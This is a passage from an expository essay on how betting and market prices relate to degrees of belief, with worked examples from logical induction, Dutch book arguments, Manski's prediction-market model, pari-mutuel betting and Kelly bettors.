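# What Market Prices Represent in Models of Idealized Reasoners

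## Prices, bets and degrees of belief

Some mathematical models of reasoning treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a simulated betting market. The best known is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Such models draw on older work in economics and philosophy on what an observer can learn from the price of a bet about the people willing to trade at that price.

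Garrabrant and colleagues consider the statement "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". Suppose a reasoner has not computed the digit and prices the statement at 10 cents. In what sense does it believe the statement to degree 0.1?

A *share* is a claim that pays $1 if a stated sentence is true, or a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. Its *price* is what one share costs, between $0 and $1, so the number looks like a probability. A *trader* is any rule that turns prices and past information into purchases and sales. A person with opinions can be a trader, but so can a short program that sells whenever the price goes above 15 cents and has no opinion about whether the sentence is true. A trader's *budget* is the most it can lose. A trader who sells a share it does not own receives the price now and owes $1 if the sentence proves true, so selling at 10 cents puts 90 cents at risk.

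### Belief as a betting price

The proposal that degrees of belief are betting prices goes back to a 1926 essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and, independently, to *La prévision* (1937) by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) restates it by defining your probability for an event as the price at which you would indifferently buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the event occurs. You must be willing to do both, because someone willing only to buy at 10 cents may think the event quite likely and the ticket a bargain. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) accordingly calls a bet fair for an agent when the agent is willing to take either side of it.

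De Finetti meant this as a definition of probability, which for him had no meaning beyond the price. Other philosophers treat belief and price as separate things connected by a rule. In one version, given in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020), a person with degree of belief p in a claim ought to pay any price below p dollars for a share in it. The distinction matters when the price and the degree of belief differ, as they do below.

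Prices must also be consistent with one another. If they aren't, a bookmaker can sell the bettor a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has degree of belief 0.51 in both a sentence and its negation. The agent therefore pays 51 cents for a share in each, or $1.02 for the pair. Exactly one share will pay $1, so the agent loses 2 cents either way. If both prices were 49 cents, the bookmaker could instead buy both shares from the agent for 98 cents and collect $1. To rule out a sure loss, the two prices must add up to $1.

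De Finetti proved the general result that a system of prices is *coherent*, meaning that it admits no Dutch book, exactly when the prices obey the laws of probability: no price is negative, the prices of an event and its opposite add to 1, and the price of a bet that either of two incompatible events will happen is the sum of their prices. A conditional probability is the price of a bet that is called off and refunded if the condition fails. Nau and McCardle derive all this from one theorem of linear algebra. It states that either some combination of the bets a person accepts loses money in every possible state of the world, or at least one probability distribution gives every accepted bet an expected value of zero or more.

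The theorem assumes that bets acceptable individually are also acceptable in combination. This is reasonable for bets too small to affect the bettor's attitude to the next one, but much less so for large ones. De Finetti also assumed a single price for buying and selling. Nau and McCardle drop this assumption because real people often have a gap between the two prices, for example buying a bet at 8 cents or less but selling it only at 13 or more. Coherence then requires only that at least one probability distribution give every bet an expected payoff within its gap.

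Even together, both assumptions imply only that a coherent bettor behaves *as if* calculating expected money from some probability distribution. Nau and McCardle add that this distribution need not be the bettor's "true" one.

### What the reasoner has not worked out

Another problem comes first, and the digit of pi is enough to raise it. Uncertainty about a coin toss is uncertainty about the world, which no amount of thinking will remove. But a reasoner that is uncertain about the digit already has everything it needs to work out the answer and just hasn't done the calculation.

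Ordinary probability theory rules out the 10-cent price. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then arithmetic guarantees that if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7, and under the laws of probability a consequence cannot be less probable than the statement it follows from. A perfect Bayesian, whose beliefs obey those laws exactly, must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning makes the probability that it is a 7 equal to 0. The only permitted prices are therefore $0 and $1.

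A bookmaker who has computed the digit can profit from the reasoner's mistake without risk, by buying the share at 10 cents if the digit is a 7 and selling it at 10 cents if it is not. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in calling de Finetti's standard implausibly strong, because the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not. To be safe, the reasoner would have to know every logical consequence of what it knows.

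Pettigrew gives a more everyday example. A first-year student learns to use truth tables and meets Peirce's law, a formula that is true in all four rows of its table but is not obviously true. The student is surely not irrational to be unsure of the formula at first and to grow more confident with each row. Yet the Dutch book argument implies that the student is irrational until the table is complete.

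Pettigrew builds on a repair that Ian Hacking proposed in 1967. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible world, so whether bets form one depends on which worlds count as possible. Hacking counted every world that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, including some that are logically impossible. The student halfway down the truth table has not yet ruled out a world in which Peirce's law fails, so a bet that loses only in worlds where the law holds is not a sure loss. Similarly, a reasoner that has not computed the digit can price "it is a 7" at 10 cents without fault. But if it has noticed that the digit either is or is not a 7, it must price the negation at 90 cents.

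This allows the price of 10 cents, but it also allows 60 cents, provided the negation costs 40. Hacking's rule limits how prices relate to one another but does little to determine which to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise object that earlier proposals for relaxing the laws of probability until a proof arrives leave open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. Roughly, their own criterion also restricts the bookmakers. It requires that no trading rule a computer can run quickly should make unlimited profits from the prices while risking only a limited loss.

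### When the fair price is not the belief

Suppose a person is betting on an ordinary event rather than a logical statement, and believes to degree p that it will happen. Her wealth will be w₁ if it does and w₀ if it does not, and u(w) is the value she places on having wealth w. Her marginal utility, u′(w), is the value to her of one more dollar, and for most people it falls as they get richer.

Offer her a tiny quantity of shares at price q. For each share, she gains 1 − q dollars if the event happens, and each of those dollars is worth u′(w₁) to her. If it does not happen she loses q dollars, each worth u′(w₀). She is indifferent between buying and selling when the two sides balance:

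p · u′(w₁) · (1 − q) = (1 − p) · u′(w₀) · q

Solving for q gives her fair price:

q = p · u′(w₁) / [ p · u′(w₁) + (1 − p) · u′(w₀) ]

So the price is her belief weighted by marginal utility, then rescaled so that the prices of the event and its opposite add to 1. If she is *risk-neutral*, meaning she cares only about expected money and not about how much the amount could vary, every dollar is worth the same to her, so the marginal utilities cancel and q = p.

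Suppose instead that she has *logarithmic utility*, meaning that her utility is the logarithm of her wealth w, so the marginal utility of a dollar is 1/w. The event is a fire in her workshop. She gives it a probability of 1/2, and she will have $50 if it happens and $100 if it doesn't. The two weights are 0.5/50 = 0.010 and 0.5/100 = 0.005, so her fair price is 0.010/0.015, or 2/3. At 60 cents she would buy about 21 shares as insurance against the fire, although she expects to lose an average of 10 cents on each. Her fair price is 17 percentage points higher than her probability. No Dutch book would reveal this gap, because she prices "no fire" at 1/3, which makes her prices coherent.

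The gap can also run in the other direction. Nau and McCardle work through a company's investment decision in which a security will be worth $36 in a good state of the economy and $12 in a bad one. It sells for $20 today, and safe bonds pay 8 percent. The decision-maker thinks the two states are equally likely. But $20 is a fair price for a risk-neutral buyer only if the probability of the good state is 0.4, since 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 12 = 21.60, which is $20 with 8 percent interest. By the formula for q, 0.4 is compatible with a belief of 0.5 because an investor who will be richer in the good state values an extra dollar less in that state. In finance, 0.4 is called a *risk-neutral probability*. The name is slightly unfortunate, since 0.4 is what a risk-neutral person would have to believe, and the actual investors may well not believe it.

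De Finetti knew that people are not risk-neutral, so in a 1974 treatise he proposed keeping bets so small that the bettor's utility is practically linear over the amounts involved. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that this is not enough. The workshop owner's case shows why. Her price of 2/3 already assumes a vanishingly small bet, and shrinking the bet does not remove the difference between $50 and $100. Kadane and Winkler therefore added the condition that the bettor's fortune, apart from the bet itself, must be independent of the event.

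*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) extends their analysis by comparing three ways of eliciting a probability from an expert: lotteries, promissory notes, which pay out if the event occurs, and scoring rules, which pay according to how close the stated probability comes to the outcome. If the expert's utility is linear in money, all three recover the belief exactly. If the utility is not linear but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still recover the belief exactly, while the other two do so only in the limit as the payoffs shrink towards zero. If the expert has both a nonlinear utility and an outside stake, all three can give the wrong probability.

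That result supports the standard defence of betting prices as well as the attack on them. If the bets are small and the bettor has no other stake in the outcome, price and belief coincide, because w₁ equals w₀ in the formula and the marginal utilities cancel again.

The defence is sound when its conditions hold, but they are hard to meet. Kadane and Winkler observed that the events on which people most want an expert's opinion are often those in which the expert has money or a reputation at stake. Trading in a market also tends to create a stake where there was none. Suppose a bettor has the same logarithmic utility and the same belief of 0.5, but has $100 whether or not the event happens. Her fair price is 0.5. If the market sells shares at 40 cents, she does best to buy until her fair price matches the market's, which takes about 42 shares. She will then have $125 if the event happens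 and $83.33 if it doesn't, and the formula gives her a fair price of exactly 0.4. Her belief is still 0.5, and her price differs from it only because of the stake she acquired by trading.

The same thing that happened to her happens to everyone in a market that has finished trading, if they can trade as much as they like. Their fair prices all agree, since any two people whose prices differed would have a reason to keep trading, but an observer can't infer from this whether their beliefs agree. Kadane and Winkler found the result "startling and unreasonable". Nau and McCardle find it unremarkable and compare it to bodies in contact reaching a common temperature. But they concede that when someone's betting price moves, an outsider can hardly ever tell whether that person has learned something, hedged a risk or changed their attitude to risk.

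Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane raised a deeper objection in *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990). Money may be worth more in one outcome than in another, even to a bettor with no other stake. Suppose a bettor thinks there is an even chance of a devaluation that would halve what a dollar buys. A dollar received after the devaluation is worth half as much, so the fair dollar price of a bet that pays $1 if the devaluation happens is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. In a currency that keeps its value, the fair price of the same bet is 1/2. Both sets of prices are coherent, and the betting behaviour doesn't show which currency is the right one to use. Keeping bets small or choosing disinterested bettors doesn't solve the problem, because it comes from the unit of payment.

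Robert Nau accepts nearly all of this but denies that it matters. In *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau, 1995), he argued that small money bets only partly separate beliefs from values, but still contain enough information to identify the best decision for the person making it. In *De Finetti was Right* (Nau, 2001), he went further, arguing that there is no number that measures pure belief, free of any attitude to money, and that statistics and economics don't need one.

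This seems right for someone choosing how to act with her own money. The workshop owner should buy insurance at 60 cents, and 2/3 is the right number for her to use in making that decision. That number is much less useful to a neighbour who wants to know how likely the fire is. People who ask a reasoner about the digit of pi generally want to know how likely something is, as the neighbour does.

A simulated market has no workshops to insure, and its dollars are entries in a ledger, but its traders still have a stake in the outcome once they hold shares. With several traders, it is also not obvious whose belief the price would represent.

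### Three traders and three readings of a price

Ada, Ben and Cyd can trade shares in a single event. They disagree about it, and they have different amounts to lose.

| Trader | Belief that the event will happen | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.95 | $20 |
| Ben | 0.70 | $40 |
| Cyd | 0.10 | $40 |

The simple mean of their beliefs is 0.583. At any price between 10 and 70 cents, Ada and Ben would like to buy and Cyd would like to sell, so they will trade. Where the price settles depends on factors not in the table, such as their attitudes to risk and the rules of the market. People who read the settled price as a probability mean at least three different things by it.

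One is *average opinion*, meaning that the price summarizes what the traders think. The difficulty is how to weight them. The mean of 0.583 counts each person equally, but a market price depends on how much money each trader has, and Ada has half as much as either of the others. If the traders have logarithmic utility, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, but traders with the same beliefs and budgets and a different utility function can produce a different price.

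Another is *pooled information*, where the price is supposed to match what a single person would believe if they knew everything that Ada, Ben and Cyd know between them. The three beliefs don't determine this probability, so no average of them can be relied on to give it. Suppose all three started at even odds and then each saw separate, independent evidence. Their odds, 19 to 1, 7 to 3 and 1 to 9, multiply to 133 to 27, which is a probability of 0.83. But if Ben saw only part of the evidence that Ada saw, his odds add nothing to hers. Multiplying just Ada's and Cyd's odds gives 19 to 9, which is a probability of 0.68. The beliefs are the same in both cases, and both answers are well above the mean.

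The remaining reading, the *unbeatable number*, requires no beliefs. In this sense, a reasoner's prices are good if no trader in some specified class can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited loss. If a reasoner prices "this digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents for one digit after another, a rule that sells one share on every digit earns an average of about 5 cents a share, because about a tenth of the digits computed so far are 7s. The rule will keep earning for as long as the reasoner keeps that price. At 10 cents, neither always selling nor always buying is profitable. Garrabrant and colleagues count it as a mark of good reasoning to give such statements about 10 percent when there is no quick way of guessing the digits. "Believes to degree 0.1" would then describe how well a price of 10 cents prevents a class of possible traders from exploiting it, and none of those traders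 needs an opinion about pi.

This last standard can barely be applied to Ada, Ben and Cyd, because they bet only once, on one event. Somebody will come out ahead whatever the price, and a single win, limited to what the losers could lose, is no evidence that the price was wrong.

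## Traders who maximize expected money on fixed budgets

The simplest assumption about Ada, Ben and Cyd is that they are risk-neutral. At a price of 60 cents, Ben, who thinks the event 70 percent likely, expects to make 10 cents on every share, so he does best to spend all $40 on shares. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what price such traders produce. Researchers studying election markets had been reading prices as probabilities, and he complained that none of them had justified this.

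### How the price settles

Manski's traders also have fixed budgets and are *price takers*, meaning that each ignores the effect of their own trades on the price. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. The market issues the two in pairs at $1 a pair, so their prices add up to $1. Buying a "no" share at 40 cents is the same bet as selling a "yes" share at 60 cents.

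Let p be the price of a "yes" share. A trader with a budget of y dollars whose belief is above p spends all of it on "yes" and gets y/p shares. A trader whose belief is below p spends all of it on "no" and gets y/(1 − p) shares. Write Y for the money of everyone in the "yes" camp and N for the money of everyone in the "no" camp. Because shares come in pairs, the two camps must end up with equal numbers of them:

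Y / p = N / (1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = Y / (Y + N)

The price p equals the fraction of the money that belongs to traders whose belief exceeds p. Only one price satisfies this condition. As p rises, traders can only leave the group betting on "yes", so that group's fraction of the money never increases and can equal p only once.

For the three traders, demand for "yes" and "no" shares is equal when "yes" costs 60 cents. Ada and Ben together spend $60 on "yes" and get 100 shares. Cyd spends $40 on "no" at 40 cents and also gets 100 shares. If the event happens, Ada and Ben split the $100, and if it doesn't, Cyd gets all of it.

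Now suppose Ben learns something that raises his belief from 0.70 to 0.99. He was already spending his whole budget, so he buys the same shares as before and the price stays at 0.60. But if the three traders' evidence is independent, the probability based on all of it rises from 0.83 to more than 0.99.

Below 60 cents, by contrast, Ben's opinion alone determines the price. Suppose he thinks the probability of "yes" is 0.55. At any higher price he would bet on "no" with Cyd, leaving only Ada's $20 on "yes", which is too little to support the price. At any lower price he would bet on "yes" with Ada, and their combined $60 would push the price back up. The price must therefore be 0.55, where Ben is indifferent and bets about $29 on "yes", just enough to balance the two sides.

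| Ben's belief | Price | Simple mean of beliefs | Wealth-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Either average rises steadily as Ben grows more confident. The price stays at 0.20 until his belief reaches 0.20, equals his belief from there up to 0.60, and stays at 0.60 after that.

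### What the price reveals about opinion

In a large market, the price is a quantile of traders' beliefs, with each trader weighted by budget. When the price is 60 cents, traders with 40 percent of the money hold beliefs below it, so it is the 40th percentile. In general, a price of p is the (1 − p)-quantile, so a price of 90 cents is only the 10th percentile, and the price is the median only when it is 50 cents. Because the percentile changes with the price, Manski denied that the price is the mean, the median or any other measure of the centre of opinion.

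The price limits what the mean belief can be. Manski considers a large population in which budgets are unrelated to beliefs, so the fraction of money held by traders with beliefs above the price is also the fraction of traders with such beliefs. At price p, a fraction p of the traders have beliefs above p and the rest have beliefs below it. The mean is lowest if the traders above p are all barely above it and everyone else is at 0, which gives p × p, or p². It is highest if the traders above p are all at 1 and everyone else is barely below p, which gives p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². The mean can lie anywhere between these limits.

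A price of 60 cents only places the traders' mean belief between 0.36 and 0.84. The range is widest at 50 cents, from 0.25 to 0.75, and narrows as the price approaches zero or a dollar, so a price of 95 cents puts the mean between 0.90 and 0.998. Manski's example is a security that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in October 2002, and other economists had read prices of this kind as the probability of war. On Manski's assumptions, the price implied that three quarters of the traders put the chance of Saddam's removal above 75 percent, and that their mean belief was between 56 and 94 percent.

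If budgets and beliefs are related, the limits still apply to the wealth-weighted average belief, but the plain average can be almost anything. For example, if one trader has $60 and a belief of 0.61, and forty traders have $1 each and think the event is impossible, the price is 60 cents but the plain average is below 2 percent.

The price also doesn't show how far the traders disagree, because a trader's purchases depend only on which side of the price their belief falls. Suppose three fifths of the money belongs to traders whose beliefs are less than a point above 0.60, and two fifths to traders whose beliefs are less than a point below it. The price is 60 cents, and it would still be 60 cents if the first group were certain the event would happen and the second were certain it would not.

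For the same reason, traders can come much closer to agreement without moving the price. Suppose each of the three sees the 60-cent price and moves their probability halfway towards it. Ada drops to 0.775, Ben drops to 0.65, and Cyd rises to 0.35. Each is still on the same side of the price as before, so each wants the same shares. In the final version of his paper, Manski (2005) shows that this holds for any revision of beliefs in which nobody's probability crosses the price.

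### Betting pools

Economists had already encountered this equilibrium in racetrack betting. In *pari-mutuel* betting, the track pools all the stakes and divides them among the people who backed the winner, in proportion to what they bet. If the track keeps nothing, a horse's price is its share of the pool. If $60 of a $100 pool is on one horse, each dollar bet on it returns $1.67 if it wins, the same as a dollar spent on 60-cent shares.

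Bettors want to see the odds before they bet, but the odds depend on the bets. In *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (1959), Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved that for any number of horses there is always exactly one set of odds at which nobody wants to change their bet. At those odds each bettor has staked a whole budget, and only on horses that offer the best value, meaning the highest ratio of the bettor's belief to the price. Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, set out how to find them. Let bᵢ be the budget of bettor i, pᵢⱼ that bettor's probability that horse j will win, and xᵢⱼ the fraction of the pool that the bettor will collect if it does. The equilibrium is the division of the pool that maximizes

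Σᵢ bᵢ log( Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ )

The bettors are still risk-neutral. The logarithm appears because it makes each bettor's spending come out equal to their budget.

Patz and Picur work through a race with three horses and three equally rich bettors. The bettors give the favourite probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 3/5, an average of 0.62, but its equilibrium price is 0.50. The bettor who gives the favourite 1/2 also gives the second horse 1/2. The second horse's price is only 1/3, so this bettor puts all their money on it.

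Real racetracks show a similar pattern, the *favourite-longshot bias*, in which favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders win less often. In 1977 the economist Mukhtar Ali derived Manski's equation for two-horse races and offered it as an explanation. Suppose the median bettor is right to give the favourite a 70 percent chance. At a price of 70 cents, only half the money would be on the favourite, too little to hold the price there, so it settles between 50 and 70 cents. Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, get the same result for the mean belief when opinions follow a common family of bell-like and skewed curves. They also show that the pool converges to the equilibrium with probability one, without anyone computing it, if bettors drawn at random from a large population arrive one at a time and each bets a dollar on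 whichever horse looks best at the current odds.

Eisenberg and Gale described the odds as "in some sense" a consensus, weighted by the amounts bet. Freeman and Pennock point out in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* that Eisenberg and Gale also noticed that the odds can fail to reflect some bettors' beliefs. This happens to Ada and Cyd whenever Ben's belief lies between 0.20 and 0.60.

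Freeman and Pennock raise the further difficulty that a bettor can sometimes gain by misreporting a belief. Ben, at 0.70, expects to make $6.67 at the 60-cent price. If he bets as though his belief were 0.50, the price falls to 50 cents, he buys 40 shares for $20, and his expected profit rises to $8. Manski's model rules this out by assuming that traders take the price as given. That is a strong assumption with only three traders, but Freeman and Pennock prove that the advantage from misreporting disappears as the number of bettors grows, and in simulations with forecasts from a real contest they found that it was rare and small. They add that pari-mutuel odds have been fairly accurate and well calibrated in practice, despite the theoretical concerns.

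### A price and a show of hands

A market resembles a vote if each trader's purchase depends only on whether their belief is above or below the price. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) makes the comparison exact for a model in which one of two answers, A or B, is correct and both are equally likely at the start. Each trader has $1 and receives an independent private signal. Traders know the probability that their own signal is right, which is above one half. The price of A is then above 50 cents exactly when most traders think A is the likelier answer. If the price is 60 cents, for example, about 60 percent of traders think A is at least 60 percent likely, so a majority think A is the likelier answer.

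When budgets are unequal, the same reasoning applies to dollars rather than people, so the price falls on the side of 50 cents chosen by a majority vote weighted by wealth. Airiau and colleagues show that when traders have equal budgets and logarithmic utility, the price instead falls on the side chosen by a vote in which each trader's weight is proportional to how far their accuracy exceeds one half. The best possible weights, however, are proportional to log(q/(1 − q)) for a trader with accuracy q.

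The choice of weights can change which outcome is judged more likely. In one example, five traders have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The most accurate trader and one of the weakest receive signals for A, and the other three receive signals for B. The risk-neutral market prices A at 40 cents, in line with the majority. The mean belief in A is 0.52, and the best weights also favour A. Someone who saw all five signals and combined them by the laws of probability would give A about a 72 percent chance.

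A larger crowd makes the price more likely to fall on the correct side of 50 cents, but it does not make the price a more accurate probability. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is almost sure to be right if there are enough of them and each is more often right than wrong by some fixed margin. The price is then almost sure to fall on the correct side of 50 cents. Suppose that 1,000 traders have signals that are each right 60 percent of the time, and 600 of the signals point to A. Together, the signals make A practically certain. The price of A is only 60 cents, because no trader has a belief above 0.60 and none will pay more.

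### Do traders bet everything?

Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, tested the model's predictions in a laboratory with 440 people, who traded in groups of eleven. In each round the computer picked one of four urns, which held 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and each trader received a private hint about how many of its marbles were blue. An asset paid 100 units if most of them were. In half of the groups the traders submitted sealed orders, and all trades took place at the single price that balanced supply and demand.

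Traders in these sealed-order markets bet about half of their money on average, and more when the price was further from their belief. They exchanged about 38 assets per round, while risk-neutral traders would have exchanged 78 or 109, depending on the urn. Yet prices were close to the risk-neutral model's predictions, which were 45, 50, 50 and 55 for the four urns. The average beliefs implied by the hints were 29, 41, 59 and 71.

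Those prices should not count as a success for Manski's model, because Mantovani and Filippin trace them to traders who acted as if they knew less than they did. These traders switched from buying to selling at a price closer to 50 than their stated belief. In the other groups, where people could watch one another trade, prices moved towards the average belief during the round. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) treats the trader who bets everything as a special case, the most extreme of those it compares.

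A programmer could still build a simulated market whose traders bet everything. If a reasoner built this way priced "this digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents, the price would mean that programs with about a tenth of the money put the chance above 10 percent and programs with the rest put it lower. The wealth-weighted average of their estimates could be anywhere from 1 to 19 percent. The price would be most useful to someone who wanted a yes or no answer and trusted how the money was divided.

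However, betting everything soon ruins that division. Suppose Ada is an excellent forecaster who bets only on events she considers 95 percent likely, and 95 percent of them happen. If she stakes her whole fortune each time, she has only a 36 percent chance of having any money left after twenty bets. Cyd needs to be right only once, because if the event in the example does not happen, Cyd owns all $100 and the price of the next share is whatever probability Cyd assigns.

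## Traders who maximize the growth of their wealth

Ada goes broke in that example because she stakes everything each time. In 1956 John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out what a bettor in her position should stake instead. Each bet multiplies a bettor's wealth by some factor, which adds the logarithm of that factor to the logarithm of her wealth. Over a long run of similar bets, the average of those added logarithms determines how fast her money grows. *Kelly betting* means choosing each stake to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, so a Kelly bettor is the same as a trader with logarithmic utility.

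At a price of 60 cents, Ada would stake 87.5 percent of her money under this rule. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.58, and a loss divides it by 8. If she wins nineteen of her twenty bets, she turns $20 into about $15,000, provided somebody keeps taking the other side at that price.

### From demand to price

Suppose a trader has w dollars and believes to degree p that an event will happen. If she buys x shares at price m, she will have w + (1 − m)x dollars if it happens and w − mx dollars if it doesn't. She chooses x to maximize

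p log(w + (1 − m)x) + (1 − p) log(w − mx)

At the maximum, a tiny extra purchase adds as much expected utility in the first case as it takes away in the second:

p(1 − m) / (w + (1 − m)x) = (1 − p)m / (w − mx)

Solving for x gives her demand:

x = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

If her belief is below the price, x is negative and she sells. When she buys, she spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth, which is the usual form of Kelly's formula. This is why the bettor with $100 and a belief of 0.5 bought about 42 shares at 40 cents. Unlike one of Manski's traders, a Kelly bettor buys more shares the further her belief rises above the price.

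Every share that one trader buys, another must sell, so the demands add up to zero. The term m(1 − m) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − m) = 0, or

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock derive this result in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), and present their derivation as a simpler version of one by the economist Mark Rubinstein. Like Manski, they assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price. They also assume that traders don't treat the price as evidence of what other people know.

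For Ada, Ben and Cyd, the price is (20 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.10)/100, or 51 cents.

| Trader | Money before | Shares bought | Money if "yes" | Money if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $20 | 35.2 | $37.25 | $2.04 |
| Ben | $40 | 30.4 | $54.90 | $24.49 |
| Cyd | $40 | −65.6 | $7.84 | $73.47 |

When traders maximize the growth of their wealth, the price rises from 51 to 63 cents as Ben's belief rises from 0.70 to 0.99. The same change in belief left the price at 60 cents when the traders were risk-neutral.

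The price is below the simple mean of 0.583 because Ada, the most confident trader, has the least money. In general, the price minus the simple mean equals the covariance of wealth and belief divided by average wealth, so the price equals the mean when wealth and belief are uncorrelated. Assuming no correlation is reasonable for a large crowd in which rich and poor hold the same range of opinions. But the assumption may fail because, as Siemroth (2014) argues in *Why prediction markets work*, traders with more to invest gain more from researching the question, so they tend to have better forecasts as well as more influence on the price. In his model, this helps the price approach the true value but also makes it a poor measure of what people think.

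### Wealth as a record of past forecasts

The last two columns of the table come from multiplying each trader's money by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, where p is the trader's probability for the event and m is the market's. After a "yes", Ada, Ben and Cyd hold 0.373, 0.549 and 0.078 of the money. If they then trade on another event of the same kind without changing their beliefs, the price is 0.746 after a "yes" and 0.264 after a "no".

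Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule. Imagine a statistician who is sure that one of the three traders has the right probability for events of this kind but doesn't know which. She gives Ada a 20 percent chance of being right, and Ben and Cyd 40 percent each. Her probability for the event is then 0.51. When the event happens, she multiplies her confidence in each trader by the probability that trader gave the event and divides by 0.51. Her confidence in Ada, Ben and Cyd becomes 0.373, 0.549 and 0.078, and her probability for the next event is 0.746. Each trader's share of the money before the payout equals her prior probability that the trader is right, and the share after the payout equals her posterior probability.

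No trader has to do this calculation, or even learn anything. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held random, fixed beliefs. They bet on a long series of events that each had a 50 percent chance of happening, and the price closely followed the fraction that had happened so far. After 15 events, 10 of which had happened, the richest traders were those with beliefs near two thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the posterior of a statistician who initially thought every frequency equally likely and then saw the same 15 outcomes. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reach the same result for traders in a more general economy and conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

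However, such a market learns only which trader to believe. The statistician treats Ada, Ben and Cyd as rival hypotheses, only one of which can be right. If she treated them as three witnesses with independent evidence, her answer would be 0.83. The Kelly market gives 0.51 in either case, because the formula ignores where the beliefs came from. Its price can never exceed the highest belief in the market, even if the combined evidence would justify much more confidence.

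### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

The same arithmetic limits how much worse the market's forecasts can be than those of its best trader. *Log loss* measures a forecaster's errors by taking the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability they gave to what happened, then adding up the results over all events. The loss on a single event is 0 if the forecaster gave the outcome probability 1, 0.69 if they gave it 0.5, and 4.6 if they gave it 0.01.

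Let L be the market's total log loss over any number of events and Lᵢ the loss of trader i, who started with a fraction wᵢ of the money. With each event, the trader's share changes by the ratio of the trader's probability for the actual outcome to the market's. Multiplying all these ratios together gives

final share of trader i = wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ)

No trader can own more than all the money, so the right-hand side is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives the bound:

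L ≤ Lᵢ + log(1/wᵢ)

Ada starts with a fifth of the money, so the market's total loss exceeds hers by at most log 5, or about 1.6, however many events there are. Over 1,000 events, her average advantage is at most 0.0016 per event. The proof doesn't assume that the events are random or that traders stick to their beliefs, so it holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The bound also stays small when there are many traders. With a million equally rich traders, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most 13.8.

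The proof also shows that the logarithm of trader i's wealth grows by exactly the market's log loss minus trader i's. Any trader who kept outpredicting the price by a fixed margin would eventually own everything and set the price. So the prices are, in a limited sense, unbeatable, at least by the forecasters already trading. Logical inductors offer a similar guarantee, but their traders need not be forecasters and their prices are not simply a mixture of forecasts.

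The growth of a Kelly bettor's wealth depends on log loss, so a trader who is more accurate than the market by another measure can still lose money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes, whose true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market prices them at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and a forecaster gives them 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster is slightly better than the market by the Brier score, which squares the errors, but loses an average of 28 cents when betting a dollar by Kelly's rule. This is consistent with the bound, because the forecaster's expected log loss is 2.73 and the market's is 2.09. The forecaster's is higher because it gave the most likely outcome a probability of only 0.04.

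Expected profit differs from both accuracy and typical growth in wealth. Gu and colleagues also describe a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.9 when its true probability is 0.6 and the price is 50 cents. The forecaster is less accurate than the market but is right to buy, and makes an average of 10 cents a share. However, a forecaster who follows Kelly's rule with these beliefs stakes 80 percent of their wealth each round. Their average wealth then grows by 16 percent a round because of a few very lucky runs, but in a typical run their wealth shrinks by about a quarter each round.

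### Betting less than the formula

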